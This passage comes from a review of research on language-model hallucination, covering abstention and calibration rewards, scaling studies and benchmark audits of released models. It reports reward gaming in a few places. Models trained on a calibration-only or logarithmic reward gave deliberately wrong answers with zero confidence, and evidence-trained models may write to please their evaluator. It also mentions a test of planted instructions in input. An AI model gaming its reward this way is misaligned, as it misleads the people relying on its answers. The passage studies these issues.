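| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 30% |
| **With retrieved documents** | | | | |
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | 87% |
| Two-way reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 100% |
| Three-way reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 34% |

The two-way reward produced the most right answers and almost eliminated abstention, as the theory about accuracy-based grading predicts. With documents, the three-way reward led to about 8 fewer right answers per 100 questions than the two-way reward, but also 29 fewer wrong ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful an error is. Compared with its results before any of this training, the model trained with the three-way reward got more questions right with documents and about 1 fewer per 100 right from memory.

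A developer can adjust this balance by changing the reward for abstaining. On CRAG with documents, the standard three-way reward produced 56.6% right answers and 19.4% wrong ones. Giving half a point for abstaining reduced errors to 15.8%, but right answers fell to 50.5%. Deducting half a point for abstaining raised errors to 26.9% and right answers to only 57.7%.

The model also seems to have learned something general about when to abstain. Its training questions came only from CRAG, but it also made fewer errors on the other three question sets. On school math problems, its error rate fell from 16.3% to 12.7%, while accuracy rose slightly and abstentions stayed below 3%. By contrast, a model fine-tuned to say "I don't know" to questions it had always failed declined 91% of the math problems.

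The results depended heavily on the grader. When Wei and colleagues used a simple rule instead of a language model to grade answers during training, the trained model declined to answer nearly every question and got essentially none right. The rule probably rejected correct answers that were worded differently, which would have made it safer to decline than to answer any question.

### Rewarding honest confidence

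Learning when to abstain doesn't help a model show how sure it is of the answers it does give. Damani and colleagues addressed this with a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons about the question, gives an answer, considers how it might be wrong and states its confidence, $q$, as a number between 0 and 1. Its reward is

$$R = c - (q-c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score for a single answer. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, a wrong one with 90% confidence loses 0.81, and a wrong one with 10% confidence loses only 0.01.

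Suppose an answer has a probability $p$ of being right. The expected reward is

$$p\left[1-(1-q)^2\right] - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The last term is smallest when $q = p$, so the model gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, stating 60% gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 100% gives 0.20. When the model states its true chance, its average reward is $p^2$, which increases with $p$, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

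The reward needs the separate point for correctness, because a model rewarded only for calibration could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues tried such a reward, accuracy fell to zero. Some other scoring rules can encourage deliberately wrong answers even with the point for correctness. A logarithmic penalty, for example, grows so large that on very uncertain questions a deliberately wrong answer can score higher than an honest attempt. In a simple guessing game, a model trained with that penalty almost always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence.

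On questions about several paragraphs, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained for correctness alone stated confidence levels that were no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones (AUC 0.50). Training with RLCR raised the AUC to 0.69 and reduced the expected calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03, with almost the same accuracy (62.1% compared with 63.0%). On six other sets of questions, the calibration error was 0.21 with RLCR and 0.46 after training for correctness alone, and accuracy was slightly higher with RLCR.

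In experiments by Damani and colleagues, ordinary reinforcement learning mostly failed to fix overconfidence that was already there. Their conclusion that it harms calibration is broader than their results support. Outside the training task, it worsened Qwen2.5's calibration, but calibration error stayed at 0.48 for OLMo 2 and rose only from 0.28 to 0.29 for Qwen3. On the training task, the error fell for Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 and rose slightly for Qwen3. RLCR reduced the error for all three models, both on the training task and outside it.

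RLCR makes answers longer. On the paragraph questions, the model wrote an average of 249 tokens, compared with 92 after training for correctness alone. Most of the extra text is discussion of possible mistakes. When the researchers told the model to leave that out, it wrote 113 tokens and its calibration error was 0.09, still far below 0.37.

RLCR does not stop a model from inventing answers. When asked who won the 2018 Jerlov Award, an oceanography prize, the model trained only for correctness named Laurence C. Smith with 100% confidence, while the RLCR model named a "Dr. David W. Schiedek" with 25% confidence. The winner was Annick Bricaud. The RLCR model's answer is less misleading, but only if the reader sees the confidence score.

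The model's stated confidence can also be far off on unfamiliar tasks. On SimpleQA, the RLCR model got 12% right and had a calibration error of 0.34. On a commonsense test, it got 91% right but had an error of 0.30, so it must have been much too unsure. The model trained only for correctness had an error of 0.09 on that test, because its constant high confidence happened to suit easy questions.

Damani and colleagues also trained a model with a reward for abstaining, giving it half a point for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer. When they then told the model to answer every question and state its confidence, its calibration error on the paragraph questions was 0.31, about ten times that of RLCR. A reward for abstaining trains a model to judge whether its chance of being right is above a cutoff, but does little to train it to distinguish a 60% chance from a 90% chance.

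### Rewarding agreement with documents

Doctors and lawyers often need an answer that rests on particular documents. Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenceRL*, trained models to give answers that are both correct and supported by the case file or legal text supplied with the question. A separate model reads each section of the file alongside the reasoning in the answer. It estimates the probability that the section supports the reasoning and subtracts the probability that it contradicts it. The section with the strongest result in either direction determines the support score, which has twice the weight of correctness in the reward. (A further part of the reward checks the answer's format.)

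The medical test used 1,000 intensive-care cases involving heart disease. Training raised the share of diagnoses from Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) that were both correct and supported by the file from 31.8% to 61.6%. Wrong diagnoses that the file contradicted fell from 11.6% to 2.4%. The model's diagnostic score, based on its top three suggestions, also rose from 37.0 to 54.5 out of 100. A model trained without the reward for support scored slightly higher, at 57.5, but based its diagnoses on the file less often.

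After training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama gave correct and supported answers to 41.0% of US bar exam questions, up from 18.8%. The gain came mostly from supporting more of its correct answers, since overall accuracy rose only from 57.3% to 60.7%, well within the margin of error of about 9 points.

Some of the medical improvement may depend on which model scored support. When Tamo and colleagues used a different evaluator, the share of correct and supported diagnoses rose by 1 to 16 points across five models, compared with 5 to 30 points with the original evaluator. The share of wrong and contradicted diagnoses fell by at most 1.8 points, compared with as much as 13. The researchers suggest that the second evaluator was less sensitive because it had no medical training. The trained models may also have learned to write in a way that the first evaluator scored highly.

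EvidenceRL does not check whether the documents are true, so a model can faithfully repeat an outdated guideline. Tamo and colleagues also warn that well-cited reasoning may look authoritative even when its conclusion is wrong. Training models to rely on evidence could therefore reduce their errors while making people more likely to accept the wrong answers that remain. None of these experiments tested whether people catch those errors.

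### Larger models

Tian and colleagues used only models with 7 billion parameters, and Chen, Damani and their colleagues trained models with 7 or 8 billion. *TruthRL* includes a test on a larger model, a Llama with 70 billion parameters. Three-way rewards reduced its average error rate from 28.6% to 21.0%, while its accuracy stayed at about 51%. On the same questions, OpenAI's GPT-5 got about 65% right and 28.3% wrong, so the trained Llama made fewer errors than GPT-5 mainly because it answered fewer questions.

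The improvement was smaller than for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, whose error rate fell by 35 points on the same tests. EvidenceRL also helped larger models less, raising the diagnostic score by 2.7 points for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, compared with 17.5 for the smallest Llama. Larger models often start with fewer errors, which leaves less to correct. Some released models now have low hallucination rates, but that alone doesn't show which kind of training produced them.

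## Comparisons of small and large models

Developers often release a model in several sizes, measured by number of parameters, with similar data and training methods. This makes the effect of size easier to isolate than the effect of a newer release. Larger models usually answer more questions correctly, but studies disagree about whether they also respond better when they lack the answer.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

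In 2022, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans found that larger models scored lower on TruthfulQA, their test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions. Researchers call this kind of decline inverse scaling. Larger models are better at predicting human writing, including its mistakes. If many websites claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, a larger model is more likely to have learned the claim.

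Post-training can counteract larger models' tendency to repeat common falsehoods, as it did for the larger versions of InstructGPT and for GPT-4. TruthfulQA is also a poor guide to current models because its questions have leaked into training data and its answer key contains errors.

In *Inverse Scaling* (2023), McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues report on a public contest they ran to find more tasks on which larger models do worse. Contestants submitted 99 tasks, and 11 won prizes because models from several developers tended to do worse on them as training compute grew. People found the winning tasks easy and agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time. In one, the model had to repeat a sentence with a typo, and larger models more often corrected the typo. In another, the prompt redefined π as 462, and the model had to answer a question that depended on that value.

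Most of these tasks test whether a model follows a prompt that conflicts with its training, which is different from testing its factual knowledge. The contest also rewarded tasks that larger models failed, so its results don't show how common such failures are. On several winning tasks, Google's PaLM models got worse up to a certain size and then improved. On a task about ignoring instructions planted in the input, models improved with size at first and then got worse.

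### From no answer to a wrong answer

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) made a broader claim in the title of their *Nature* paper, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They compared 32 models from 2020 to 2023: ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve BLOOM models from BigScience, an open research project. Some were base models, and others had been through post-training.

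The models added numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambled anagrams, and answered questions about science and geography, such as which city within 27 km of Toronto has the most people. They also did practical text tasks, such as shortening the talks in a conference schedule. The researchers worded each question in 15 ways and collected about 4.2 million responses, which software sorted into correct, incorrect and avoidant. They also calculated the hallucination rate, under another name.

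Correct answers became more common as models grew and received more post-training, but so did wrong ones. Between GPT-3 ada, a base model with 350 million parameters, and text-davinci-003, an RLHF model with 175 billion, avoidance fell drastically and wrong answers replaced much of it. Avoidance rose slightly in GPT-3.5-turbo and almost disappeared in GPT-4. The LLaMA models changed in the same direction, but less.

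To separate the effects of size and post-training, Zhou and colleagues compared nine pairs of LLaMA and BLOOM models in which both versions had the same size and pretraining but only one was post-trained. The post-trained versions avoided questions much less often and gave many more wrong answers. Size also had a separate effect, since among base models wrong answers became considerably more common and the hallucination rate rose as training compute grew.

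The early models' avoidant responses were mostly text that couldn't be read as an answer. A base model asked to add two numbers, for example, might write another sum. Such responses reflect an inability to do the task rather than caution, so they don't show that the early models were more honest. Post-trained models more often avoided a question by saying that they didn't know, which Zhou and colleagues call a positive trend, but they did not do so consistently or often enough to make up for the overall fall in avoidance.

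The change still matters because readers can easily see that irrelevant text is useless, while a plausible city name might be right. The study is therefore good evidence that failures became harder to recognize as models learned to answer questions. It is much weaker evidence that models became less likely to admit ignorance, since the base models rarely did so.

Readers cannot protect themselves by doubting only the answers to questions that look hard, because models also fail on easy ones. In a survey, people estimated how difficult the questions were. Models made more mistakes on the harder questions, but no LLaMA model got 60% right even at the lowest level of difficulty. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear improvement on easy ones. Models also did not reliably avoid questions more often as the questions got harder.

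In a second survey, participants, mostly not experts, judged whether the models' responses were correct, incorrect or avoidant, and could also say they were unsure. They often accepted wrong answers, including on questions that people recognized as difficult. They rarely did so on easy additions and on a wider range of anagrams, where answers are simple to check. Anyone can compare the letters of an anagram with those of the proposed word, but few people can check from memory a claim about the largest city near Altea. Zhou and colleagues analyze these mistakes by question difficulty, so the survey does not show whether people miss more of a large model's errors than a small one's.

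The paper's criticism of models on easy questions is mostly that they failed to improve. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, a researcher quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, praised the paper but overstated this result, summarizing it as finding that larger models become less reliable on simpler questions.

The paper covers no model released after 2023 and none that uses tools or long reasoning. In a follow-up document, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of examples of similar failures from o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The examples show that newer models still had these problems, but not how common they were.

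### Errors that build up within an answer

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) argues that larger models go wrong faster as an answer continues. Eleven models from the Qwen3, OLMo and Llama families, with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, wrote biographies from FActScore, long answers to LongFact++ questions, and descriptions of people and things from WildHallucinations, a set of topics that users had asked real chatbots about. Anthropic's Claude split the answers into claims and checked each one, using web search for the first two sets and saved web pages for the third.

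Chakrabarti then fitted a curve for each model relating a claim's chance of error to its position in the answer. The table gives the results for Qwen3 on biographies. The last two columns are derived from the published figures. The odds of an error are the chance that a claim is wrong divided by the chance that it is right.

| Parameters | Claims supported | Error rate at start | Relative rise | Error rate at end | Odds of error multiplied by |
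|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.7% | 97.0% | 1.6% | 99% | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 13.4% | 90.1% | 5.8% | 95% | 2.3 |
| 4 billion | 28.1% | 66.5% | 38.7% | 92% | 5.9 |
| 8 billion | 47.5% | 42.4% | 63.2% | 69% | 3.1 |
| 14 billion | 67.2% | 15.8% | 127.2% | 36% | 3.0 |
| 32 billion | 65.1% | 13.8% | 229.6% | 45% | 5.2 |

The largest model's error rate rises from 13.8% to about 45% over the course of an answer. The smallest model's error rate hardly changes, but only because almost everything it writes is wrong from the start. The largest model still makes fewer errors at every point. The table therefore contradicts the title if reliability means how far a reader can depend on a claim.

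The same holds for the other families and question sets. In all nine comparisons between the largest and smallest model of a family, the largest had the lower error rate at both the start and the end. However, Qwen3's 32-billion-parameter model seems to end its biographies with more errors than the 14-billion one, although the estimates are too uncertain to be sure. On WildHallucinations, the largest Qwen3 model has a much lower error rate than the smallest at the start (45% against 89%) but only a slightly lower one at the end (85% against 92%).

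Chakrabarti reports that the relative rise in errors within an answer grows up to 39-fold with model size, from 5.8% to 229.6%. This comparison leaves out the smallest model, whose rise isn't statistically significant. Much of the growth comes from the choice of measure. An error rate that starts at 90.1% can rise by at most 11% in relative terms, while one that starts at 13.8% can grow sevenfold. Odds have no such ceiling, and for the same two models, the odds of an error are multiplied by 2.3 and 5.2, about a twofold difference. The 4-billion-parameter model has the steepest rise in odds. Chakrabarti replies to a similar worry by showing that errors rise significantly within answers in 20 of 22 tests, which confirms that answers get worse as they go on, but not that larger models are much more prone to it.

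An alternative fit in the paper's appendix puts the largest model's relative rise at 110% instead of 230%, and its final error rate at about 43%. The choice of method therefore greatly affects the relative rise but hardly changes the final error rate.

The pattern could still mislead readers. Someone who checks the first few claims from the largest model will usually find them correct and may then trust the rest, which are much less accurate. With the smallest model, errors in the opening claims warn the reader early.

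### Does one invention lead to another?

Chakrabarti's explanation is that models build on their own mistakes. If a model wrongly writes that a scientist was born in Lyon, that statement becomes part of the text it continues, and the model may then add a school in Lyon and a teacher who taught there.

The study looked at pairs of consecutive claims in answers that contained both true and false claims. The smallest Qwen3 model got the next claim wrong 74% of the time after a correct claim and 80% after a wrong one, a ratio of 1.08. The 8-billion-parameter model got it wrong 29% and 50% of the time, a ratio of 1.71. An error therefore predicted another error more strongly in the larger model. But the larger model was still more accurate after a wrong claim than the smallest model was after a correct one.

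A run of errors doesn't prove that the first one caused the rest. The answer may have reached a part of the subject that the model knows poorly, and writers tend to put well-known facts first. Restricting the test to mixed answers excludes topics the model knows entirely or not at all, but it doesn't rule out this explanation.

A further experiment intervened in the writing itself, using a stronger model as a reference. At each step, the disagreement about a possible next token $x$ is

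$$\delta(x) = \log p_M(x) - \log p_O(x),$$

where $p_M$ is the probability from the model under study and $p_O$ the probability from the reference. The average squared disagreement splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = (\mathbb{E}[\delta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}[\delta].$$

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 50% each to Paris and Lyon as a birthplace, while the reference assigns 90% to Paris and 10% to Lyon. With natural logarithms, the disagreement is −0.59 for Paris and 1.61 for Lyon. The average is 0.51, which contributes 0.26 to the total when squared, and the variance contributes 1.21. The average disagreement is small, but if the model picks Lyon, it gives an answer with a probability of only 10% under the reference. Chakrabarti calls the variance "risk". Its share of the total rose from 31% to 49% between the 1.7-billion and 14-billion-parameter models, although both the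 squared average and the variance shrank.

After an error began, the experiment adjusted the model's probabilities to reduce the variance while keeping the average disagreement the same. This cut the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35–74% across six models. The result is good evidence that a model's output after a mistake can be improved, but it is less clear that reducing the variance caused the improvement. The reference model determines which words become less likely, so some of its knowledge may enter the text even when the average disagreement stays fixed. The method also requires running the stronger model alongside the original, and Chakrabarti presents it as an upper limit on what a practical method might achieve.

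The study is also relevant to whether a model can detect its own errors. The model's uncertainty about the next token jumped at the first invented claim, but half of that increase disappeared within one token. A standard detector that compares the meanings of repeated answers scored the invented claims that followed about 30% lower than the first. A model may therefore seem more certain when elaborating on a mistake than when making it.

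Chakrabarti is the paper's only author, and no human checked a sample of Claude's labels. The error rates in the table don't depend on the reference model, but the risk analysis does. Replacing the reference with DeepSeek-V3, a model from a different family, preserved the main contrast between short-lived uncertainty and longer-lasting disagreement.

### How many facts a model can hold

Larger models can recall more facts partly because they have more parameters in which to store them. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites estimates that models can store about 2 to 3.6 bits of information per parameter. Recording which of 500 possible years a university was founded in takes about 9 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters could store at most about 220 million such dates, which would leave no capacity for anything else, including the ability to write sentences.

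Li tested models on questions that can be answered only from memory, not by reasoning, such as the year National Pingtung University of Education was founded. Across 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points of accuracy. The gains were largest for moderately obscure facts. Even small models correctly recalled the most famous facts, and very large models still missed most of the rarest.

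Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy on obscure facts at a given model size rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Other research that Li cites found that the size needed for a given level of general ability halves about every 3.5 months. If that applied to obscure facts, accuracy would have risen by about 1.3 points a month.

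Li's explanation is that better training can pack language and reasoning skills into fewer parameters, but an arbitrary date takes up the same space however good the training is. If so, a new small model may write as well as an old large one while remembering no more obscure facts than an old small one. The gap between writing quality and closed-book accuracy would then widen over time for models of a fixed size. This is an inference, since Li did not measure writing quality, and it does not apply to models that can look up facts.

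Benjamin and Lawrence reran the analysis from the first version of Li's paper and found that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers in the key. They also found that the code raised negative scores to zero, which inflated small models' scores, although the paper stated that it did not. Fixing these problems cut the estimated size of GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, so such estimates for commercial models deserve little trust. But accuracy still rose with size, and the lack of improvement over time held up in every check. Li's revised version removes 89 doubtful questions and no longer deducts points for wrong answers.

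The number of times a fact appears in training data matters as well as the size of the model. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored whether the references were real, accurate and relevant. For 16 models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters, they fitted the formula

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48\log_{10}P + 0.46\log_{10}S - 5.19),$$

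where $P$ is the number of parameters in billions, $S$ is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ keeps the result between 0 and 1. According to the formula, making a model ten times larger helps about as much as having 1,600 times as many works on the topic. The two factors explain about 60% of the variation in quality, so training and other differences between models also matter.

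The largest model Smith and colleagues tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, but only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. They estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the rural topic. This estimate is rough, since the rounded coefficients above give about 33 trillion. Looking up the references would be far cheaper than building a model of either size.

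Size also changed what the errors looked like. Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters gave nine references on political science, and eight were the same book with different publication years. Qwen3 with 8 billion used the surname Smith for a first author in all 24 topics. Readers might well notice such repetition. Models of every size also cited real papers with a wrong detail, such as the journal or a co-author, which is harder to spot. Among Llama models, the share of references that the researchers' software could fully verify rose from 30% at 8 billion parameters to 72% at 405 billion. (Matthew Smith co-founded the company behind that software. His co-authors tested it against human judgments and found that it never accepted an invented reference.)

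*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes facts that a model never stored from those it stored but can't recall when asked directly. The share of facts never stored fell from 85% in models with 1 billion parameters to 23% in those with 27 billion, and failures to recall made up a growing share of the errors. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them directly. Reasoning before answering reduced this to 11–12%. For facts that large models have already stored, better recall may therefore help more than additional size.

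### Does size help a model admit ignorance?

Jackson and colleagues found that among openly available models, accuracy on AA-Omniscience clearly rose with size, but the hallucination rate did not consistently fall. Two Nvidia models, with 9 and 49 billion parameters, had better net scores than models of similar or greater size. Llama 3.1 405B also beat the larger Kimi K2 models. Jackson and colleagues attribute this to Llama's hallucination rate of 51%, one of the lowest at the time.

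Hallucination rates are hard to compare across model sizes, because a larger model fails on fewer and probably more obscure questions. *PhantomBench* (2026) avoids this problem with questions about concepts that don't exist, so no model can know the answer. Qwen3 models generally got better at abstaining as their size increased to 14 billion parameters. But the 32-billion-parameter version hallucinated much more often, as did the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. In some cases these models did worse than the smallest in their family.

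Very small models can also guess too readily. When Benjamin and Lawrence deducted a point for each wrong answer on Li's questions, models with fewer than a billion parameters averaged about −0.39 per question, compared with 0.51 for those above 500 billion. The small models had less factual knowledge, but they also guessed more and refused less when they lacked the answer. Zhou and colleagues found the opposite trend among early base models, whose failures often weren't answers at all.

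Increasing model size therefore narrows the gap between fluency and accuracy more reliably than the gap between how confident a model sounds and how likely it is to be right. The claim about fluency assumes that the smaller models already write well, because none of these studies measured fluency. The experiments in *TruthRL* suggest that training affects the confidence gap more than size does. These studies also did not test whether readers accept more false claims from larger models, which would require showing people errors from small and large models of the same family and comparing how many they catch.

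## Test records and audits of released models

Comparisons between releases can't separate the effects of size, data and training, but they do show what users actually got.

### More answers and more errors from o3

In April 2025 OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, and reported that both hallucinated more on the PersonQA test than o1, a reasoning model it had released in late 2024. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* describes PersonQA as a set of questions and publicly available facts about people. The first two rows of the table give the card's results, as quoted by Willison (2025), and the last two are calculated from them.

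| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| "Hallucination rate" in the card | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| Remainder, probably abstentions | 37% | 8% | 16% |
| Wrong among questions not answered correctly | 30% | 80% | 75% |

The card defines its hallucination rate only as how often the model hallucinated. It also says that PersonQA measures accuracy on attempted answers, but the shares of right and wrong answers would then add up to 100%, and they don't. The figures make more sense as shares of all questions.

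On that reading, o3 answered 29 more questions per 100 than o1, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong. OpenAI similarly explained that o3 makes more claims overall, so it makes more accurate claims and more inaccurate ones. The smaller o4-mini got fewer questions right than o1 and more wrong. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses one, o1 scores 31, o3 scores 26 and o4-mini scores −12. But o3 beats o1 if a wrong answer loses less than about 0.7 points.

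Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, found the rise from 16% to 33% interesting but doubted that it justified dozens of headlines. He also noted that OpenAI seemed to have shared no further details of PersonQA. The result is good evidence that o3 guessed more than o1 on these questions, but it does not show that reasoning models in general hallucinate more.

### A year of AA-Omniscience

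AA-Omniscience, run by the outside firm Artificial Analysis, gives a longer record. The test consists of difficult closed-book questions on professional subjects. When it launched in November 2025, the best net score (right answers minus wrong ones, per 100 questions) was 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, according to Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 67.2% at the start of September (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

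In the table, the words in brackets are effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before answering. The wrong-answer figures and those marked "~" are calculated from published figures, and rounding makes some rows differ by a point.

| Model | Right per 100 | Wrong per 100 | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original questions** | | | | |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54 | 41 | 88% | 13 |
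| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57 | 37 | ~86% | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55 | 22 | ~49% | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | ~59 | 38 | 92% | ~21 |
| Claude Fable 5 (max) | 65 | 22 | 64% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 67 | 24 | 73% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 63 | 19 | 51% | 43 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 50 | 8 | 15% | 42 |
| **Version 1.1** | | | | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68 | 22 | ~69% | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | ~65 | 17 | 50% | 48 |
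| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2 | 4% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 5 | 11% | 54 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | – | – | 59% | – |

Accuracy and net scores rose substantially within a year. The most accurate model in April gave 37 wrong answers per 100 questions, and the most accurate one in September gave 24. Since the leading models already wrote well, the gap between writing quality and accuracy almost certainly narrowed on this kind of question.

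Hallucination rates changed less steadily. OpenAI's rate rose from about 86% for GPT-5.5 to 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) notes that accuracy rose by 4 points at the same time. Wrong answers fell by about 19 per 100 questions, and new knowledge can account for at most about 4 of those. Most of the improvement must have come from the model declining to answer more of the questions it would have got wrong.

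The same change in behavior is even clearer in Google's models. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro were about equally accurate, at 54% and 55%, but the newer model gave about half as many wrong answers.

Anthropic's models moved the other way. Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions. It got 1.8 more right and 1.8 more wrong per 100 questions than Fable 5, so the net score did not change. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5, an earlier release, also answered more often when uncertain than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and that its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%.

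The November result for GPT-6.2 Astra is harder to interpret. Its hallucination rate was 59%, compared with 50% for GPT-6 Astra on the same version of the test, which shows only that the newer model was less likely to abstain when it lacked the answer. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the newer model's accuracy only as a rank, second to Claude Fable 5.2. If that ranking includes Fable 5.1, GPT-6.2 Astra got at least 68% of the questions right and at most 19% wrong. GPT-6 Astra got at least 17% wrong, because it was not among the three most accurate entries at the start of November, the lowest of which scored 66%. The newer model may therefore make more errors than GPT-6 Astra, about the same number or fewer.

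### Equally capable models, different habits

Models with similar overall ability differ greatly in how often they guess. At the end of September, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53 on the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's combined measure of ability in areas such as coding, science and office work. Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports hallucination rates of 15% for Argon and 51% for Astra. Per 100 questions, Astra got 13 more right than Argon but also about 11 more wrong, so their net scores (right answers minus wrong ones) were almost the same. Argon is the better choice if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about 1.1 times the benefit of a right one.

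A month later, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported an index score of 59 for Gemini 4 Carbon, one point above Claude Opus 5.5. On AA-Omniscience, about 7% of Carbon's answers were wrong, compared with about 21% of Opus 5.5's (leaving out partly correct answers). The index itself gives non-hallucination a 5% weight, which probably gives Carbon about 2 points more than Opus 5.5, more than its overall lead.

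This spread suggests that high hallucination rates are avoidable with current technology. Experiments on smaller models have shown that changing the reward for abstaining can greatly change how often a model guesses, and developers can adjust the same reward for large models. However, readers can't tell from the scores how Google trained Argon and Carbon, or whether other developers wanted their models to guess more. A developer may also have changed a model's caution by accident while improving something else.

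A model that answers more cautiously can give fewer right answers. Argon got 5 fewer questions right per 100 than Gemini 3.1 Pro and about 14 fewer wrong. Argon is Google's newer and more capable model and is unlikely to have known less, so it probably declined some questions that it could have answered. Carbon recovered much of this loss. On version 1.1, its hallucination rate was 11%, compared with 4% for Argon, but it got 10 more questions right per 100 and only about 2.5 more wrong. Carbon is therefore the better model unless one wrong answer does more harm than about four right answers do good.

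A model can have the lowest hallucination rate and still be of little use. On the original questions, Jackson and colleagues list MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with a hallucination rate of 1%. A model that small can store few obscure facts, so it must have declined to answer nearly all the questions.

### Why published rates disagree

Argon's hallucination rate is 15% in some reports and 4% in others. Both figures come from Artificial Analysis and use the model's high effort setting, but the first is for the original questions and the second is for version 1.1. The revision hardly affected GPT-6 Astra, whose rate went from 51% to 50%. It probably affected Argon more because Argon made so few errors. On the original questions, Argon gave about 8 wrong answers per 100. If a handof those questions were ambiguous or had a wrong answer in the key, correcting or removing them would have eliminated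 a large share of its errors. The same correction would make little difference to a model with 19 wrong answers per 100.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reported a hallucination rate of 55% and a net score of 40 for Claude Fable 5 at its release, which together imply an accuracy of about 61%. In September, Artificial Analysis reported an accuracy of 65.4% and a hallucination rate of 63.6% for the same model. Claude Opus 5 has a similar discrepancy. The Decoder reported a hallucination rate of 50%, but the model's accuracy of 61% and net score of 37 on the August leaderboard imply a rate of about 62%. Artificial Analysis may have rerun or regraded the models, or the earlier figures may be for different settings. In either case, comparing an old model's rate from one report with a new model's rate from another could show a rise or fall that never happened.

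Differences between the top effort settings seem to matter less. GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 at high effort and 43 at the two settings above it. A score may also partly reflect answers from a model other than the one listed. Anthropic's safeguards send some requests to a different model, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions put to Fable 5. The results describe the product customers can buy, but they are slightly less informative about Fable 5 itself.

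Some secondary reports also misstate the definition of the hallucination rate. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy as 54% and its hallucination rate as 88%, then defines the rate as wrong answers divided by all answers. That definition can't be right, because the two figures add up to more than 100%. The model gave wrong answers to 88% of the 46% of questions it didn't answer correctly, or about 41 questions per 100.

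Developers also publish their own figures. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, but OpenAI changed the figure the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). A spokesperson told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the test run. Variation of that size could nearly double a rate of 4.2% or almost eliminate it, but it matters little to the 51% that Artificial Analysis measured for the same model. The two rates can't be compared because they come from different tests.

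### Presentation and analysis scored separately

None of these tests measures how well a model writes. AA-Briefcase, another Artificial Analysis test, comes somewhat closer to measuring polish and substance together. Models work on simulated multi-week business projects with thousands of source files and produce spreadsheets, presentations and memos. The firm rates presentation and analytical quality separately on the Elo scale, which was devised for chess. A lead of $D$ points normally corresponds to a chance of

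$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

of winning a direct comparison, so 100 points means about 64%.

Gemini 4 Carbon gained 293 points over Argon for presentation and 120 for analysis. Under the usual Elo formula, judges would prefer Carbon's presentation about 84% of the time and its analysis about 67% of the time. Presentation improved more than analysis, which is the pattern people describe when they worry that polish is improving faster than substance.

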